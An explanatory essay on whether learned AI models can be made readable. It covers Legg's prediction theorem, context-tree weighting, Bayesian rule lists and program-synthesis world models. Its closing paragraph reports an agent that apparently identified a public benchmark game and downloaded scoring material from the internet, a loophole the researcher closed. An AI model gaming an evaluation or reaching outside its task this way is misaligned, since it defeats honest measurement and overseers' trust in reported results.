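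Wyeth soon qualified the argument in *Paradigms for computation* (Wyeth, 2025). He still thinks that Legg essentially ruled out a simple, general and high-performing learner that starts from nothing and learns as the data arrive, but he warns against an "easy misapplication" of the theorem to learners that have a training phase. A short program can read the beginning of its input as the description of a learning algorithm, which can be as complex as anyone likes, and then run that algorithm on the rest. To defeat this program, an opponent would need to know the beginning of the input as well as its code. Training data have the same role for a language model, so the theorem allows a short training rule to produce a powerful predictor.

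Legg's inequality gives almost no lower limit on how complex the finished model must be, because a language model doesn't learn every sequence even up to a very low complexity. It predicts from a window of recent text with a fixed maximum length. Suppose the window holds a million symbols, and the sequence consists of a million and one 0s followed by a single 1, repeated forever. Just before the last 0 and again just before the 1, the window contains only 0s, so the model must make the same prediction both times and will be wrong at least once in every round. A program of a few lines can print this sequence, so its complexity is very low. People know that language models are complicated from looking at them, not from the theorem. Wyeth probably meant the theorem as an analogy, and it is a reasonable one, since a predictor that handles more kinds of sequence will often have to contain more.

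### Which information the theorem requires

A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by 0s forever. The complexity of that sequence is about a million, and the predictor gets about half of the random bits wrong before it reaches the 0s. A slightly more sophisticated predictor finds the shortest repeating block that fits the data. If the data consist of one random million-bit block repeated over and over, it makes no more errors once the block has appeared twice. By then its predictions depend on a million bits of detail, all of which came from the data, and its program is as short as before.

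K(p) therefore measures what the program contains before the first bit arrives. For the coin learner, this is the rule, not the content of the hypotheses. But the objection to transparent learning algorithms is about the content of the hypotheses, and it rests on the assumption that the rule may well be short.

Legg does prove that some single sequences need a complex predictor. To build one, he takes a predictor that always follows whichever short predictor has made the fewest errors so far, and chooses each symbol to differ from its prediction. As a result, every short predictor makes infinitely many errors. He notes that the extra complexity needed for such a sequence must be information that nobody can learn by observing it. The stored number *h* suggests what this information might be, since it is a fact about which programs run forever. Unlike that fact, a predictor could learn from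 a long enough text that tires are usually black.

Legg also shows that the hard sequences are practically impossible to compute. If a program prints a sequence and, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the *n*th bit, then a short predictor can learn that sequence, and the same predictor works for all such sequences, however complex. After *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and predicts with the earliest one whose output matches the bits so far. So if a computer could imitate a data source at any reasonable speed, Legg's theorem gives no reason to think that predicting it in the long run takes a long program.

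Nobody could run this predictor either, because after only 100 bits it would need something like 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. Legg observes that his main theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, since flipping a bit takes so little of it. A predictor fast enough to use will fail on some sequence that a slightly longer and slightly slower program can print. This version of the theorem is probably the most relevant to real AI systems, and it supports Wyeth's case. But the sequence that defeats the predictor comes from running a copy of it and reversing its guesses. Tires and weather don't produce sequences this way, although an opponent with a copy of the AI might.

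The better reason to expect a useful AI to contain many facts is that knowing them prevents mistakes. An AI that already knows about tires will make fewer mistakes about them than one that has to learn, and people would not accept a billion mistakes while it learned. Legg's definition allows any finite number of errors, and he suggests that later work consider the speed of learning.

A commenter on *Paradigms for computation* suggested another way around the theorem. If the laws of physics are simple, perhaps the world is simple enough for a glass-box learner to be useful. Wyeth answered that an AI also has to work out where it is. It observes the universe through a few sensors in one place, and specifying that place may take far more information than specifying the laws (he calls this *indexical complexity*). He seems right that simple laws don't make an observer's data simple. Even a learner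 that knew the laws couldn't feasibly derive the colour of a tire from them, so in practice it would store the colour.

### Long programs that people can read

Even where the theorem requires a long program, that program can still be readable. A telephone directory for a large city has high complexity, because no short program would print all the names and numbers, but anyone can use it. Legg's own predictor is an even better example, since it consists of a few lines of instructions and one enormous number, and people know exactly what the number means even though they can't calculate it. The programs that the predictor runs may well be opaque, but they would be just as opaque if *h* were short. Conversely, the Collatz program is about ten lines long, but nobody knows what it will eventually do.

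The theorem also sets only a minimum length. The argument that compressed programs look like noise applies to programs that are already as short as possible, and Legg's proof allows a designer to make a predictor ten times longer by adding labels and explanations. Legg writes that highly complex theories of prediction will "naturally" be very difficult to analyse. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, and Byrnes's point about the number of facts supports it. But the theorem doesn't establish it, and the respondent's claim that better AIs must be harder to interpret depends on this separate assumption.

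### Blum's speedup theorem

Wyeth also appealed to Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem. Weisstein, in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, gives a version for yes-or-no questions. It says there is a question that a program can answer for every input, but for any program that does so in T(x) steps on input *x*, another needs only about the logarithm of T(x). On a large enough input, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps might shrink to around 700, up to a constant factor. The theorem also applies to the faster program, and this can be repeated without end, so no program is close to optimal. Wyeth infers that there need not be an optimal algorithm at the boundary between the possible and the impossible, and that improvement may go on forever.

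Only rather special questions behave this way. The commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* who traced the speedup to stored answers explained that the question in the proof involves simulating a long list of programs, with vastly more time for those near the top. The stored answers are the results for the first few programs. Eventually they include the fact that a certain program never halts, which may be true but impossible to prove. The extra length in Blum's faster algorithms is therefore much like that in Legg's general predictors, since both store facts about which programs run forever. There is also no general method for finding the faster algorithms, as van Emde Boas notes in his survey, *Ten Years of Speedup*.

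In principle, a fast algorithm doesn't have to be long if we consider only algorithms that people could prove correct. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a short program that spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that some algorithm solves the problem within some time limit, 10% calculating those limits for the given input, and 80% running whichever algorithm has the lowest limit so far. Apart from start-up time, it takes at most five times as long as the best limit that anyone could prove. But the start-up time is impractically long. For a proof of just 1,000 bits, Hutter's estimate exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps.

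Hutter's program may end up running an algorithm that no one has ever seen, but people can rely on the answer without reading the algorithm, because the program accepts only algorithms that come with a proof. This works only if someone can state the problem exactly. Hutter writes, "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all", and acting safely in the world is a poorly specified problem.

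Legg's theorem adds little to the case that learned content will be unreadable. That case still depends on how many facts the world contains and whether anyone can find a readable way to organize them. The theorem does rule out a computable learner that is both short and as general as Solomonoff induction. Legg suggested that it might be reasonable to restrict both the sequences and the predictors. Practical methods such as the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which many file-compression programs use, are already restricted in this way and can learn some complex sequences but not others.

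## Context trees and rule lists, whose hypotheses people can read

One respondent to Byrnes recommended restricting how people build an AI, as security engineers do with software, instead of trying to secure it afterwards. For example, programmers can easily be sure that code they wrote entirely themselves has no backdoor (a hidden way into the program), but it is hard to be sure of this for a program from the internet.

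Even a mild restriction can settle a question that is otherwise open. For example, computers have checked the Collatz conjecture well past the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the space most programs use to store a whole number. If a designer lets hypotheses apply the Collatz rule only to starting numbers that fit in 64 bits, every sequence is certain to reach 1.

Context trees and rule lists are far more restrictive. Each hypothesis applies simple tests to the data, and each series of results leads to a probability. No hypothesis can run forever, and the designer knows what every test means before the learner sees any data.

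### Averaging over every tree

A *suffix tree* predicts the next bit of a sequence from the most recent bits. If the bits record wet and dry days, one tree might give a 70% chance of rain when yesterday was wet. When yesterday was dry, the chance might depend on the day before, with 40% if that day was wet and 20% if it was dry. This tree has three leaves, one for each prediction, and anyone can read it.

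Nobody knows in advance which questions will be useful, so the learner's hypothesis class contains every tree up to some maximum depth D. There are 5 trees of depth 2 or less, 458,330 of depth 5 or less, and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth 10 or less, which is too many for any computer to update one at a time. In 1995, Willems and colleagues described a shortcut in *The context-tree weighting method*. It gives exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian average over all the trees, but the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to D.

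The method stores a single large tree, the *context tree*. Each node stands for a context, such as "the last bit was 0", and counts the 0s and 1s that have followed that context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the node's estimate is

$$P(\text{next bit is }1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 after a single 1, and approaches the observed frequency as the counts grow. The product of a node's estimates for the bits that in fact arrived is a single number, P_e, which measures how well that node predicts on its own. The method then combines the nodes from the bottom of the tree upwards:

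$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12\,P_e(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1)$$

Here *n* is a context, and *n*0 and *n*1 are the two contexts that extend it one bit further back. The first term of the sum represents the trees that stop at *n*, and the second represents those that split on the earlier bit. At the maximum depth no tree can split further, so P_w equals P_e.

Take D = 1 and the data 01010. The first bit serves only as context, so the learner has four bits to predict.

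| Context | Bits that followed it | Successive estimates | P_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 | 3/128 |
| Last bit was 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2 × 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Last bit was 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 × 3/4 | 3/8 |

The tree with no questions contributes half of 3/128, which is 3/256. The tree with a question about the last bit contributes half of 3/8 × 3/8, which is 18/256. The total is 21/256, so the tree with the question has a posterior probability of 18/21, or 6/7. Since the last bit was 0, that tree gives a 5/6 chance that the next bit is 1, while the tree with no questions gives 1/2. The weighted average is 11/14, or about 79%.

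The halves in the formula amount to a prior over trees. Each tree's prior is the probability of building it by flipping a fair coin at each node to decide whether to stop or add another question. With a maximum depth of 2, the tree with no questions has a prior of 1/2, and the other four trees have 1/8 each. Multiplying out the formula produces one term for each tree, weighted by that tree's prior.

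So the rule is about as short as Solomonoff's, and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Kontoyiannis and colleagues, in *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020), added an algorithm that finds the most probable tree and others that sample from the posterior. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) extends the exact calculations to a new family of priors, which lets designers state their expectations about the tree separately from the method of computation.

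A computer can also check a tree easily. For example, it can find out whether a suffix tree ever predicts a 1 with more than 90% probability by looking at every leaf. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a tree has a finite number of leaves.

### An agent that plans with context trees

Hutter's AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with a rule that picks the action with the highest expected reward over a fixed number of future steps. Nobody can run AIXI either. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced Solomonoff's programs with suffix trees, and AIXI's exhaustive search of possible futures with a random sample of them. The resulting agent ran on one eight-core computer.

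They tried it on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one door and a pot of gold is behind another. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earns 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In another task, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid in which every square looks the same, so it has only its past moves and rewards to work out where it is. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only the walls beside it and a few hints about nearby food and ghosts.

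The agent did as well as or better than two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in all the comparisons. U-Tree did well on most tasks but was slow, completing only about 50,000 steps in two days. The researchers watched their agent play Pac-Man and saw that it avoided walls, looked for food and ran away from ghosts, but had not learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

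They discovered this by watching the game. Reading the trees would have been much harder. Each step of Pac-Man takes up 26 bits, 2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward. The agent has a separate context tree for each of the 24 bits it needs to predict, and each tree goes back at least 96 bits, or about 3.7 steps of the game. A single step can add as many as roughly 2,500 nodes to the trees. A person who knew the encoding could say what any node meant, for example that a pattern of walls and food followed a move to the left. But the fact that ghosts are dangerous would be spread across many leaves in several trees.

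In a smaller task such as rock-paper-scissors, a patient reader could probably find the opponent's rule in the agent's trees. The opponent plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise chooses at random.

The agent also has some guarantees that hold whether or not anyone reads its trees. If what happens next depends only on a limited stretch of recent history, in a way that never changes, and the trees go back far enough, the average squared error of its predictions over *n* steps shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*n*)/*n*. Veness and colleagues also argue that its rewards should approach the best possible, though they admit the argument isn't completely rigorous. The argument assumes the agent can never make a mistake it can't recover from, which is reasonable for a grid but not for an AI that acts in the world.

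### A list of rules for predicting strokes

The bits in a context tree mean something only to a person who knows the encoding. A *rule list* is easier to read because its conditions are in ordinary words. It is a series of "if … then" rules, and the first rule that applies to a case gives the prediction.

Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues (2015) developed *Bayesian rule lists* in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*. Their learner first collects combinations of conditions that occur often in the data, such as "over 60 and paralysed on one side". A hypothesis is an ordered list of rules built from these combinations, and the prior favours short lists with few conditions in each rule. Rule lists have no shortcut like the one for context trees, so the learner explores them by randomly adding, removing or moving a rule at each step. It visits each list in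 proportion to the list's posterior probability.

The researchers used the medical records of 12,586 people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. About 14% of them had a stroke within a year. The learner could choose from more than 4,000 drugs and medical conditions, as well as age and sex, and this is one of the lists it produced:

| Rule, in order | Estimated risk of stroke |
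|---|---|
| Paralysis on one side, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Otherwise, a disorder of the brain's blood vessels | 47.8% |
| Otherwise, a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Otherwise, a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Otherwise, altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Otherwise, 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

Even this list takes some care to read, because the 4.6% in the sixth row is the risk only for people aged 70 or younger to whom none of the first five rules applied.

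The researchers measured accuracy by the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Single lists scored about 0.76 on patients whose records the learner had not used. CHADS₂, a points system doctors already used, scored 0.72. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and is practically unreadable, scored 0.77.

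When the researchers averaged the predictions of many lists from the posterior, as Bayes' rule recommends, the score rose to about 0.775, level with the random forest. But nobody can read an average of thousands of lists, so to get a readable model they had to pick one list and ignore the rest of the posterior. Context tree weighting has the same problem, since its predictions come from all the trees together and the most probable tree may hold only a small share of the weight. A posterior can therefore be hard to read even when each hypothesis in it is easy to read. In the stroke study, using one list instead of the average lowered the score by about 0.02, which seems a small loss.

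### When a small model is accurate enough

Rudin made the general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to explaining an opaque model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs, as many researchers do. The simpler model must be wrong somewhere, she argues, because otherwise people could use it in place of the original. She also thinks that people often don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based only on age, sex and past offences, that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score whose formula is secret.

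Work on pneumonia shows what people can gain from reading a model. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a rule learner trained on the same data had concluded that asthma *lowers* the risk. Hospitals had been treating asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. The researchers decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. Sankaran (2024) reports in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that in 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again in a model that people could read and edit, so they could remove it.

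This is a strong argument for readable models, though spotting the problem required a reader who knew about asthma. The rule accurately summarized the records. It was dangerous only because the hospital would use it to decide on treatment, which would change the facts that had made it accurate.

Semenova, Rudin and colleagues have argued that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple, which would explain why small models sometimes do as well as large ones. They expect this to happen more when outcomes are noisy. For example, whether someone has a stroke in the next year depends on many things that aren't in the records, so a complicated model has little extra to learn.

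Not all the recent evidence favours Rudin. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. On real tables of up to 10,000 rows, it predicted better than the usual methods, even after those methods had hours of tuning. Rudin's case is strongest on tables like these. But the main competitors were large collections of decision trees, which people can't read either, so we can't tell from this result how much accuracy people would lose by using a short rule list.

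Frost, Lipton and Moshkovitz (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, accept that short lists can be less accurate and propose a compromise in which a short list decides the cases it can and passes the others to an opaque model. Suppose the best possible list has 5 rules, decides 60% of cases and makes 10 mistakes. Their algorithm will then find a list with at most 20 rules that decides at least 30% of cases and makes at most 40 mistakes. This seems useful when people mainly want reasons for routine decisions. It is less reassuring for safety, because the opaque model may well get the unusual cases, and the guarantee doesn't cover that model's mistakes.

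The data on strokes, arrests and pneumonia also all came in columns that people had already named. Doctors had decided what counts as a mini-stroke and recorded who had one, so the learner only had to choose among their concepts. A rule list over the raw brightness values of a scan would have the same format, but "if pixel 4,012 is darker than 0.3" is no easier to interpret than a number in a neural network. Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to data with meaningful features, which much of the data a general-purpose AI has to learn from lacks.

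### Readable questions in an unreadable tree

A tree can be too large to read even if its questions are meaningful. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions along every path has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) leaves. Reading them all at ten seconds each, eight hours a day, would take about a year.

Such a tree can be necessary for a very simple pattern. Suppose the next bit is 1 whenever the last 20 bits contain an odd number of 1s. Changing any one of the 20 bits changes the answer, so a suffix tree can't stop early on any path and needs all of its million leaves. A person can state the pattern in one sentence, but someone given only the leaves might read thousands of them without noticing it. With a maximum depth of 20, the prior gives this tree a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus 1,048,575, so the learner would need a great deal of data before this tree had the largest weight.

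Lipton anticipated this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where he wrote that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguished the size of a model from the work of following it to one prediction. A very large tree can take little work to follow. Anyone can answer 20 questions and see why the million-leaf tree made a particular prediction, but that gives them almost no idea of what it will predict for other inputs. Sankaran adds that knowing a prediction can be worked out by hand doesn't tell us how much effort that takes or whether the prediction is accurate.

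This kind of opacity is still milder than that of an arbitrary program. A computer can search a million leaves in well under a second, and the answer is certain. People could rely on a tree they had never read if they could express their worries as questions about its leaves. This is fairly easy for "Does the predicted risk ever fall when a patient has asthma?" but much harder for "Will this agent ever hurt someone?", because none of the Pac-Man agent's bits represents hurting someone.

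### Whether readers notice mistakes

Being able to read a model is supposed to help people notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of features such as the number of bathrooms. Some saw a version with two features and others a version with eight, and some could see the weights while others saw only a black box. The versions made practically the same predictions, so any difference in what people did had to come from what they saw.

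Participants who could see a model with two features were the best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. The model was badly wrong about some apartments in the experiments, such as a small one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights were less likely to notice and correct these mistakes than people with the black box. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them, so they paid less attention to the odd apartment.

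Lage and colleagues (2019) tested which features of a readable model slow people down. They gave participants small sets of rules to apply and made the rules more complicated in controlled ways. Participants took longest when the rules relied on newly defined concepts, which they had to keep in mind while reading the rest. A learner that invents its own concepts to shorten a long hypothesis may therefore make it harder to follow.

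The apartment result is surprising, and it should make people doubt that a visible model automatically makes its users more careful. It is weaker evidence about safety checks, because the participants were online workers making quick estimates with a model beside them. The experts who found the asthma problem examined the model before anyone used it, and had time to ask why it contained something so strange. An AI developer would presumably want that kind of examination. But the pneumonia model had a modest number of parts, and a million parts would overload experts too.

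### What the restricted classes leave out

A suffix tree can't use bits further back than its maximum depth, so it can't track whether the total number of 1s so far is odd or even, although a program could do this with a single stored bit. It also has to branch on recent bits in order, starting with the latest. If each bit copies the one 50 places back, the tree must branch on all the bits in between, which takes about 10¹⁵ leaves. The prior favours small trees, but small trees correspond to simple patterns only for some kinds of data.

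Trees also can't store a fact once and use it everywhere. In the four-by-four grid, the agent only needs to know which square it is on and how each move changes that. A suffix tree has no place to store the current square, so it has to treat different sequences of moves as different contexts, even when they lead to the same square, and learn separately what follows each one. In Byrnes's tire example, a tree would have to learn that tires are black separately in every context where one might appear.

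Rule lists share this weakness. They can combine the features that people supply, but they can't represent objects that persist while out of sight, or a general law that applies to any two objects. A list can assign a risk to patients with a blocked artery, but it can't describe blood flowing through the artery.

Restricting hypotheses to these formats works well when a modest number of meaningful features carries most of the information. People can then know the learning rule and read the hypothesis, often with little loss of accuracy. A world model covering ghosts, tires and arteries would be either inaccurate or enormous in this format. The odd-or-even pattern and the copied bit each take only a line or two of code, which is one reason other researchers let the learner write its hypotheses as programs.

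## World models learned as computer code

Unlike the suffix tree, a program can keep the agent's current square in one variable, and it can record once that tires are black, in a function that all its other parts use. *Program synthesis* is the automatic search for a program that meets some requirement, which here is to predict what an agent has observed. Solomonoff induction also uses programs as hypotheses, but it considers every string of bits that a universal computer can run. Program synthesis tries far fewer programs, usually in a language that programmers already use, such as Python. The hope is that the learner can represent almost anything and people can still read the result.

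### Propose, run, score, revise

Suppose an agent in a room four squares wide has recorded ten moves. The learner first proposes a program in which moving right always adds 1 to the agent's column number. It runs this program on the ten records and compares the predictions with what happened. Nine match, but on the seventh move the program predicts column 5, when the agent was against the wall and stayed in column 4. The learner then looks for a change that removes the error. It could add a rule that moving right does nothing in column 4, or a rule that nothing happens on the seventh move. Both versions match all ten records, so the learner must score programs on more than fit, usually by also favoring short or general ones.

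Kevin Ellis and colleagues built an early system of this kind, *DreamCoder* (2020), and applied it to eight domains. In its "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In one "sleep" phase, it finds pieces of code that recur in the solutions and adds them to a library as new functions. In the other, it trains a neural network on made-up programs to guess which functions a new task will need. The library assigns a probability to every program, which gives DreamCoder an explicit prior that changes as the library grows. Reusable functions make later programs shorter, but they are also newly defined concepts, which slowed down the participants in Lage and colleagues' study.

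Most recent systems ask a large language model to propose the code, which makes the search practical because the model has learned from a huge amount of human-written code. The designers know the format of the hypotheses and how the system scores them, but the part of the prior that determines which programs are proposed at all is inside a neural network, and nobody can write it down. The objection to transparent learning algorithms is about a known rule that produces unreadable content, whereas these systems are closer to producing readable content by a rule that nobody fully knows.

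### One program or hundreds

Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced WorldCoder in 2024. It uses a language model to write a single Python program, with one function for how the world changes after each action and another for the reward. If the program's output doesn't match a recorded observation, the language model rewrites the program. The finished program runs without the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the language model builds a simulation of the world instead of acting as one.

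Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that searching for one program to describe everything is impractical even for Atari video games. Their learner writes hundreds of small programs instead. It shows a language model a few moments of play, asks for possible causes of each change, and then asks for a short program for each cause. One program might cover the player's speed when someone presses left on a platform. The learner fits a weight θ to each program, discards those with weights below 0.01, and repeats the process when new data arrive. To predict a feature such as horizontal speed, it multiplies the programs' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

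$$p(v)\propto\prod_i p_i(v)^{\theta_i}$$

Suppose the player's speed *v* can be −2, 0 or 2. A program about pressing left gives these speeds probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Another, about touching a wall, gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. If the two programs have equal weights, the combined model gives −2 and 0 about 49% each. If the wall program has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, the chance that the player stops rises to about 94%. Someone who had read only the program about pressing left would expect the player to keep moving.

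The researchers tested the method on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new map. PoE-World and WorldCoder started from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and had at most 3,000 further steps to learn from. Both used the same planner to choose actions. PPO is a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error. The Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's.

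| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Reached the key, either map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | No |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | No |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | No |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | Yes |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | No |

PoE-World learned quickly but lost at Pong by a wide margin, and its planner reached the key in only 5 of 9 attempts on the original map. That number fell to 2 when the researchers removed a few extra rules that exclude impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet don't line up with the conveyor belt. The accuracy of the next-step predictions barely changed, so it was a poor guide to whether the model was good enough for planning.

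For Montezuma's Revenge, the more accurate of the two systems' programs was also more than 40 times as long. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and wrongly allowed the player to fly around the map and fire bullets. Anyone who had played the game could probably have found these mistakes in a few minutes. PoE-World's program had more than 4,000 lines and represented platforms and ladders correctly. On random frames from the game, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's.

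A reader can follow a single program from start to finish and arrive at the prediction. With hundreds of weighted programs, each one is easy to read, but the prediction depends on all the programs that apply and on their weights. Some of the programs also record a pattern without explaining it. One of PoE-World's programs represents a jump as a list of vertical speeds: −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9. A reader can recognize the player going up and coming down, but the program contains no general law of gravity.

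### Checking a learned recipe

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, present OneLife, which also weights many small programs. They tested it on a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model played one episode to collect data. It had no rewards and no instructions about this game's rules, though the researchers did tell it what such games are generally like. OneLife then asked a language model to explain each change it had recorded as a "law" with two parts, a condition for when the law applies and an effect. This is a condensed version of one:

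```
if action == "Make Stone Pickaxe" and wood >= 1 and stone >= 1:
    wood = wood - 1
    stone = stone - 1
    stone_pickaxe = stone_pickaxe + 1
```

A reader can check that the recipe uses up one piece of wood and one of stone, and that the player can never end up with a negative amount of either. A reader who knows the game might also notice that the law doesn't mention a crafting table, which the player places first in the researchers' own plans for making a wooden pickaxe or sword. The law may omit the table because one was always nearby when the player made a stone pickaxe during the episode. Trying the recipe with no table nearby would show whether the law needs that condition.

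The conditions also make OneLife's model easier to read than PoE-World's. A computer can list the laws whose conditions hold in a particular situation, and the reader can ignore the rest. But the remaining laws can still conflict. In one law skeletons stay where they are, and in another they move at random, so reading either one alone would be misleading. The language model's comments can also mislead. According to a comment in the first skeleton law, it applies only to skeletons that "aren't otherwise engaged", but the condition below the comment is always true.

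To test the whole model, the researchers had it rank 7 to 11 candidates for the game's next state, of which one was true and the others each broke a rule. OneLife ranked the true state higher than a strong baseline did in 16 of 23 scenarios. The baseline applied PoE-World's method of fitting weights to the laws that OneLife had written, so the result supports OneLife's way of weighting laws but doesn't compare the two complete systems.

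OneLife assigned the true state a higher probability than any impossible state 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the baseline, 8.5% for a random model and 0% for WorldCoder. It did better at choosing between plans. In all three tests it picked the better of two, for example making a sword before fighting zombies instead of attacking them at once. The printed laws mostly look sensible, but this is evidently a poor guide to how well hundreds of predictions fit together.

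### Who chose the words

Wentworth's test for a causal diagram was to replace its labels with random strings. The pickaxe law would then look something like this:

```
if a == 13 and v[5] >= 1 and v[6] >= 1:
    v[5] = v[5] - 1
    v[6] = v[6] - 1
    v[11] = v[11] + 1
```

A reader can still see that the action uses up one unit each of two things and produces one unit of a third, which is more than anyone could learn from four lines of numbers in a neural network. But the reader can't tell that the law is about tools and has no reason to suspect that a table is missing.

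The learner was given the words in the original law. Khan and colleagues rewrote Crafter so that its entire state is available as named quantities, including wood, hunger and the positions of zombies. The state also contains a list of 22 achievements, such as defeating a zombie and making a stone pickaxe. A language model that sees an action called "make stone pickaxe" needs very little data to guess the recipe. It may also fill in details from other games. One learned law lets the player's health recover until it reaches 20, which is full health in Minecraft.

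PoE-World depended on its designers in a similar way. It uses OCAtari, software that finds objects in a game's memory and labels them "player", "ladder" and so on. The software was not reliable enough, so the researchers corrected it by hand for both games. They say that testing the full set of Atari games was infeasible because every game would need such corrections. They also wrote the function that determines whether two objects are touching. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a newer system that starts from the same kind of labelled objects and a short file of guidance about the game.

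People therefore supply most of what makes these programs meaningful to a reader. The names they choose are still useful. In Crafter, the variable called "stone" counts the player's stones, because the game's own code connects the two. The names also let someone search 4,000 lines for every mention of a ladder. A name that a language model invents is less trustworthy, because it is only the model's guess at what the variable represents and may be wrong in the same way as the comment about skeletons.

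### Games with no supplied objects

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tried the approach without supplying any objects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to decide which cells make up an object. Rodionov had a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run files, write its current theory of the game as a Python program. The program had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly. He also repeatedly told the agent to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

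Rodionov's templates specified where the agent should put the game's rules, the code that draws the screen and the code that plans. Some of Byrnes's respondents wanted to know the format of the learned material even if its concepts were new, and the templates partly achieve this. The software also helped expose gaps by producing a warning each time the agent painted in by hand a detail of the screen that it couldn't explain.

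A program that passes the replay test may still be wrong about screens that the agent has never seen. Solomonoff's programs pose the same problem, since they can agree on all the data so far and then diverge. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this problem for the same games. A separate critic checks programs that have passed the test for numbers that fit only one layout and generalizations that the evidence doesn't support. It might catch a rule like "nothing happens on the seventh move". The system can also revise how it divides the screen into objects, so it can change the objects its rules refer to as well as the rules themselves.

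Keeping only one program can make an agent slow to give up a mistaken theory. Rodionov suspects that his agents sometimes kept improving a wrong model when they should have looked for another. In one run, an agent needed 1,008 actions to complete a first level, compared with a human baseline of 61. He suggests keeping several models at once, as a Bayesian learner would, though a reader would then have several programs to understand.

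In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared agents that had to maintain a program with agents that only had to describe the game in prose. All of them could still write short scripts. The score combines the number of levels an agent completed with how few actions it needed compared with people.

| Requirement, using GPT-5.5 at its higher effort setting | Average score |
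|---|---|
| Description in prose | 72.5 |
| Prose and a program | 69.7 |
| The same, with regular simplification | 73.1 |
| The same, with fixed templates and exact replay checks | 74.8 |

Rodionov tried four combinations of model and effort. The version with replay checks scored highest in all four, sometimes narrowly. The requirement to write a program, on its own, raised the score in only one. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent that wrote only prose completed all 183 levels and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov cautions that the games became public before this model came out, so they may have been in its training data.

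This matters for safety because it suggests that the program may contain only part of what the agent uses to choose its actions, with the rest in its notes or in the language model's computations, which nobody can read. In one of Rodionov's early tests, an agent appears to have worked out which public game it was playing and downloaded a scorecard or related material from the internet. He closed the loophole and discarded the result. Someone who read only the agent's model of the game would have had no reason to expect this behaviour.

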